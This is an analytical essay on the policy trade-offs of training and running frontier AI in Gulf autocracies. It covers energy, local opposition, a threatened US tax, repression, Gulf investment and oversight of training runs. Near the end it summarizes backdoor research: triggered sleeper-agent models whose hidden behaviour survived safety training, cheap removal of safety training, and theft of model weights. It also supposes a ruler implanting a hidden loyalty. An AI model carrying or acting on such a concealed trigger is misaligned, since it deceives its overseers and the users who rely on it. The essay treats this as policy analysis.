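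The practical argument for it is that training may need more power than American sites can supply. In the RAND report *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), Pilz, Mahmood and Heim projected that a single training run could need 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030 if past growth continued. They warned that slow permits and grid connections could push American companies abroad. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first.

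### American opposition to data centers

In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. A separate Annenberg survey found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Bragg (2026) reports in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that voters favored limits in 52 of 53 ballot measures across 13 states. In July, New York became the first state to freeze large data centers, according to *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (Stan, 2026).

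How far this favors the Gulf depends on the cost of delays. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million over its life, while a doubling of its electricity price would cost it $441 million. Before the Iran war, getting from project approval to running chips took about 22 months in the UAE and about 24 in the United States.

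With another year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would drop to fourth. Local opposition is therefore a good reason to build abroad but a weak reason to choose an autocracy, since Finland, Canada and India are democracies. Much of the data the authors needed is proprietary. They also want democracies to build more, but they ranked the UAE near the top despite that preference.

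Gulf capital is harder to replace, but it can also pay for data centers outside the Gulf. MGX is backing a French campus expected to cost over $30 billion. *Compute in America* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a domestic alternative in which companies would get faster permits in special zones in return for stronger security. Faster federal permits would help with paperwork but would not resolve local opposition, such as a town's vote against a data center.

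### President Trump's statement of November 20

At a White House news conference on November 20, 2026, President Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately added that they could, but would pay a "tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet told his officials and said he would block a project in Finland.

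Trump gave no rate, start date or list of companies. Bragg notes that Congress holds the power to tax and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to act. The statement was therefore a threat, with no order or bill behind it. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), Trump argued that China would otherwise "take all of them" and added, "We want them to build it here."

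The tax threat conflicts with the administration's policy. In July, BIS had made it easier for eight American companies to bring chips into the UAE. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that Gulf technology companies could benefit. Since G42 probably owns Stargate UAE's chips, a tax on American builders might not apply to that project. The tax could also encourage more Gulf ownership, which would worry opponents of these deals more than American ownership does.

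### Strategic power and repression

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a host government real leverage if it could credibly take that capacity offline. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that moving a large training cluster would be slow and expensive, and that the United States might end up promising to defend it. Google's charitable arm funded the paper, which sets out questions for later research.

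No government has yet used an AI campus this way, so the danger is a matter of argument, supported by the history of oil. There is more direct evidence of repression:

- Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists.
- Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, received a ten-year prison sentence in 2018 for his social media posts.
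- In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about users.

These cases show what the two governments have been willing to do, but none required a frontier model or a large campus. A police force that wants to search intercepted messages can run an open-weight model on a few dozen chips. A campus could make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough, but refusing to build one would not prevent it.

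Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI could reduce autocrats' dependence on skilled workers, who may demand rights, and on soldiers, who may turn against them. This is plausible over the long term, but current systems provide little evidence of it, and a ruler would need to control the models as well as the data center.

Members of Congress have focused on China and on lost American capacity. Senator Chuck Schumer complained in May 2025 that the administration had not explained how the Gulf states would keep the chips from reaching China. The Cipher Brief reports a longer-term worry that American companies will build in the Gulf instead of at home. Whether that reduces American capacity depends on whether chips or power are in shorter supply. CNAS argued in 2026 that chips are the bottleneck, in which case each one installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas. Microsoft's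 chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the bottleneck is power, which would mean Gulf sites can use chips that would otherwise sit in storage.

### Gulf money and Dario Amodei's change of position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies should set the terms for introducing powerful AI. In 2024 the company ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares, CNBC reported. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

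Amodei estimated that the region had at least $100 billion to invest and said Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He also warned that the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors "soft power", and said Anthropic should refuse if they asked for more than a financial return. Although he had changed his position on investment, he still opposed large AI data centers in the region.

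Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX helped lead another in February 2026. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, and Humain has invested in xAI, so Gulf state funds have invested in three leading American developers. Amodei's message is good evidence that he expected pressure, but it does not show that investors have changed a safety decision or a model's behavior, and no such case is public.

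Keeping data centers out of the Gulf would not remove this influence, because investors there can put pressure on a company even if it has no data center in the region. Developers could guard against it more directly by disclosing any promises they make alongside a share sale, such as to provide access to models or to build in the investor's country.

### Stopping a dangerous training run

If tests during a training run in Abu Dhabi suggested that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's engineers could stop the run from California, and the host could cut the power. American officials would have fewer options. Lawfare notes that US regulators lack jurisdiction over data centers abroad. They could pressure an American operator or withhold the next chips, but they couldn't send an inspector without the host's consent.

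The difference from a domestic site is smaller than it first appears, because the United States has no general law that lets an official halt a training run at home. What matters more is who trains the model:

| Who trains the model | Who can stop the run | Outside safety tests | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer at an American-run site | developer, operator or host | mostly voluntary, as at home | state law, and EU law if it sells there |
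| Gulf company at an American-run site | company, operator or host | if the company agrees | EU law if it sells there |
| Gulf company on its own machines | company or host | if the company agrees | EU law if it sells there |

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents. These duties depend on the developer and its market, so a company that moves its training run to Abu Dhabi is still bound by them. A Gulf developer that kept its model for domestic use could fall outside both laws.

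Government safety institutes usually test models remotely, under agreements with developers, and can do this wherever the chips are. Checking what happened during training is harder, because evaluators need the developer's logs and some way to confirm that the logs are complete. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, none from the Gulf.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that autocracies are more likely to hide accidents, citing Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea. The comparison best fits a state-run laboratory. At Stargate UAE, American employees would know about a failure and could report it from outside the country, although local staff might be afraid to report it.

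Training frontier AI in autocratic states could either ease or intensify racing between developers. According to the Carnegie paper, a clear democratic lead reduces the pressure on developers to neglect safety. If American companies controlled most of the Gulf's chips, building data centers there could widen their lead over China. But the extra compute could intensify competition among American companies. In his 2025 message, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies made ever closer deals in the region. No study has measured which effect is larger.

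### Could a host retrain a model to serve its ruler?

A government with a copy of a model's weights could retrain the model on examples of the answers it wanted, such as ones that praise the ruler or help identify critics. Such retraining is cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. Governments also have an interest in controlling models' output. China, for example, has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

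For a state that wants to retrain a closed model, the hard part is getting the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identified 38 ways to attack them and concluded that developers could not yet reliably keep out the most capable states. A host state is better placed than most to steal the weights because it also controls the building. But it can retrain an open-weight model without stealing anything, so the added danger from theft depends on how much better the closed model is than open ones.

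A hidden loyalty would be harder to detect than open propaganda. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told it was 2024. They reported that this behavior survived standard safety training. A ruler could in theory use the same technique to make a model favor the government only in a crisis, though nobody has documented a government doing so.

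A developer that keeps its original weights at home can check the copies it runs abroad against them. This is harder if the model is trained abroad, because there is no trusted original.

### The points that divide the two sides

The Gulf's location, one of its main selling points, is an advantage only for inference, because distance from users doesn't matter for training. Training also puts a developer's newest weights and methods on site, so it carries more risk than inference and benefits less from the location.

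In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considers large data centers in non-democratic countries a smaller danger than China's own AI industry, because running frontier models doesn't give the host the ability to develop better ones. But he warns that a government could seize the machines and use the models stored on them.

A promise to do only inference would be hard to verify. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 GB300 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a national fleet, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train.

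Carnegie cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Even if the UAE finished its 5-gigawatt campus by then, the campus would account for less than 5% of that. Supporters can fairly call this too little to threaten the American lead, but Carnegie says a single-digit share could give a host country leverage. A single large site also matters more for training than its share suggests, because a training run needs many chips in one place.

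Having an American company operate the site makes secret use by the host state less likely, but it doesn't protect the site from seizure or missiles, and it doesn't address Gulf investment in the developers. Opponents have more reason to worry if G42 both owns and runs the chips.

Carnegie estimates that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4% of American production in 2025 and expects 1 to 2% in 2026. If Washington refused to export chips to a Gulf state, that state therefore could not easily build a comparable training cluster with Chinese hardware, though that could change as Huawei expands.

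These findings would give each side a reason to reconsider:

| Question | What should move supporters | What should move opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training or inference? | an inference site secretly trains a frontier model | inspectors show that they can reliably tell the two apart |
| How much compute? | a host threatens to cut capacity to win a dispute | the US share holds steady as the Gulf sites fill |
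| Who operates it? | a host forces an American operator to hand over weights | independent audits, including surprise visits, find no misuse |
| Is there another supplier? | a refused buyer waits instead of turning to China | Huawei delivers a large training cluster abroad |
| Does investment buy influence? | an investor gets a developer to weaken a safety rule | developers publish their investors' terms and refuse improper requests |
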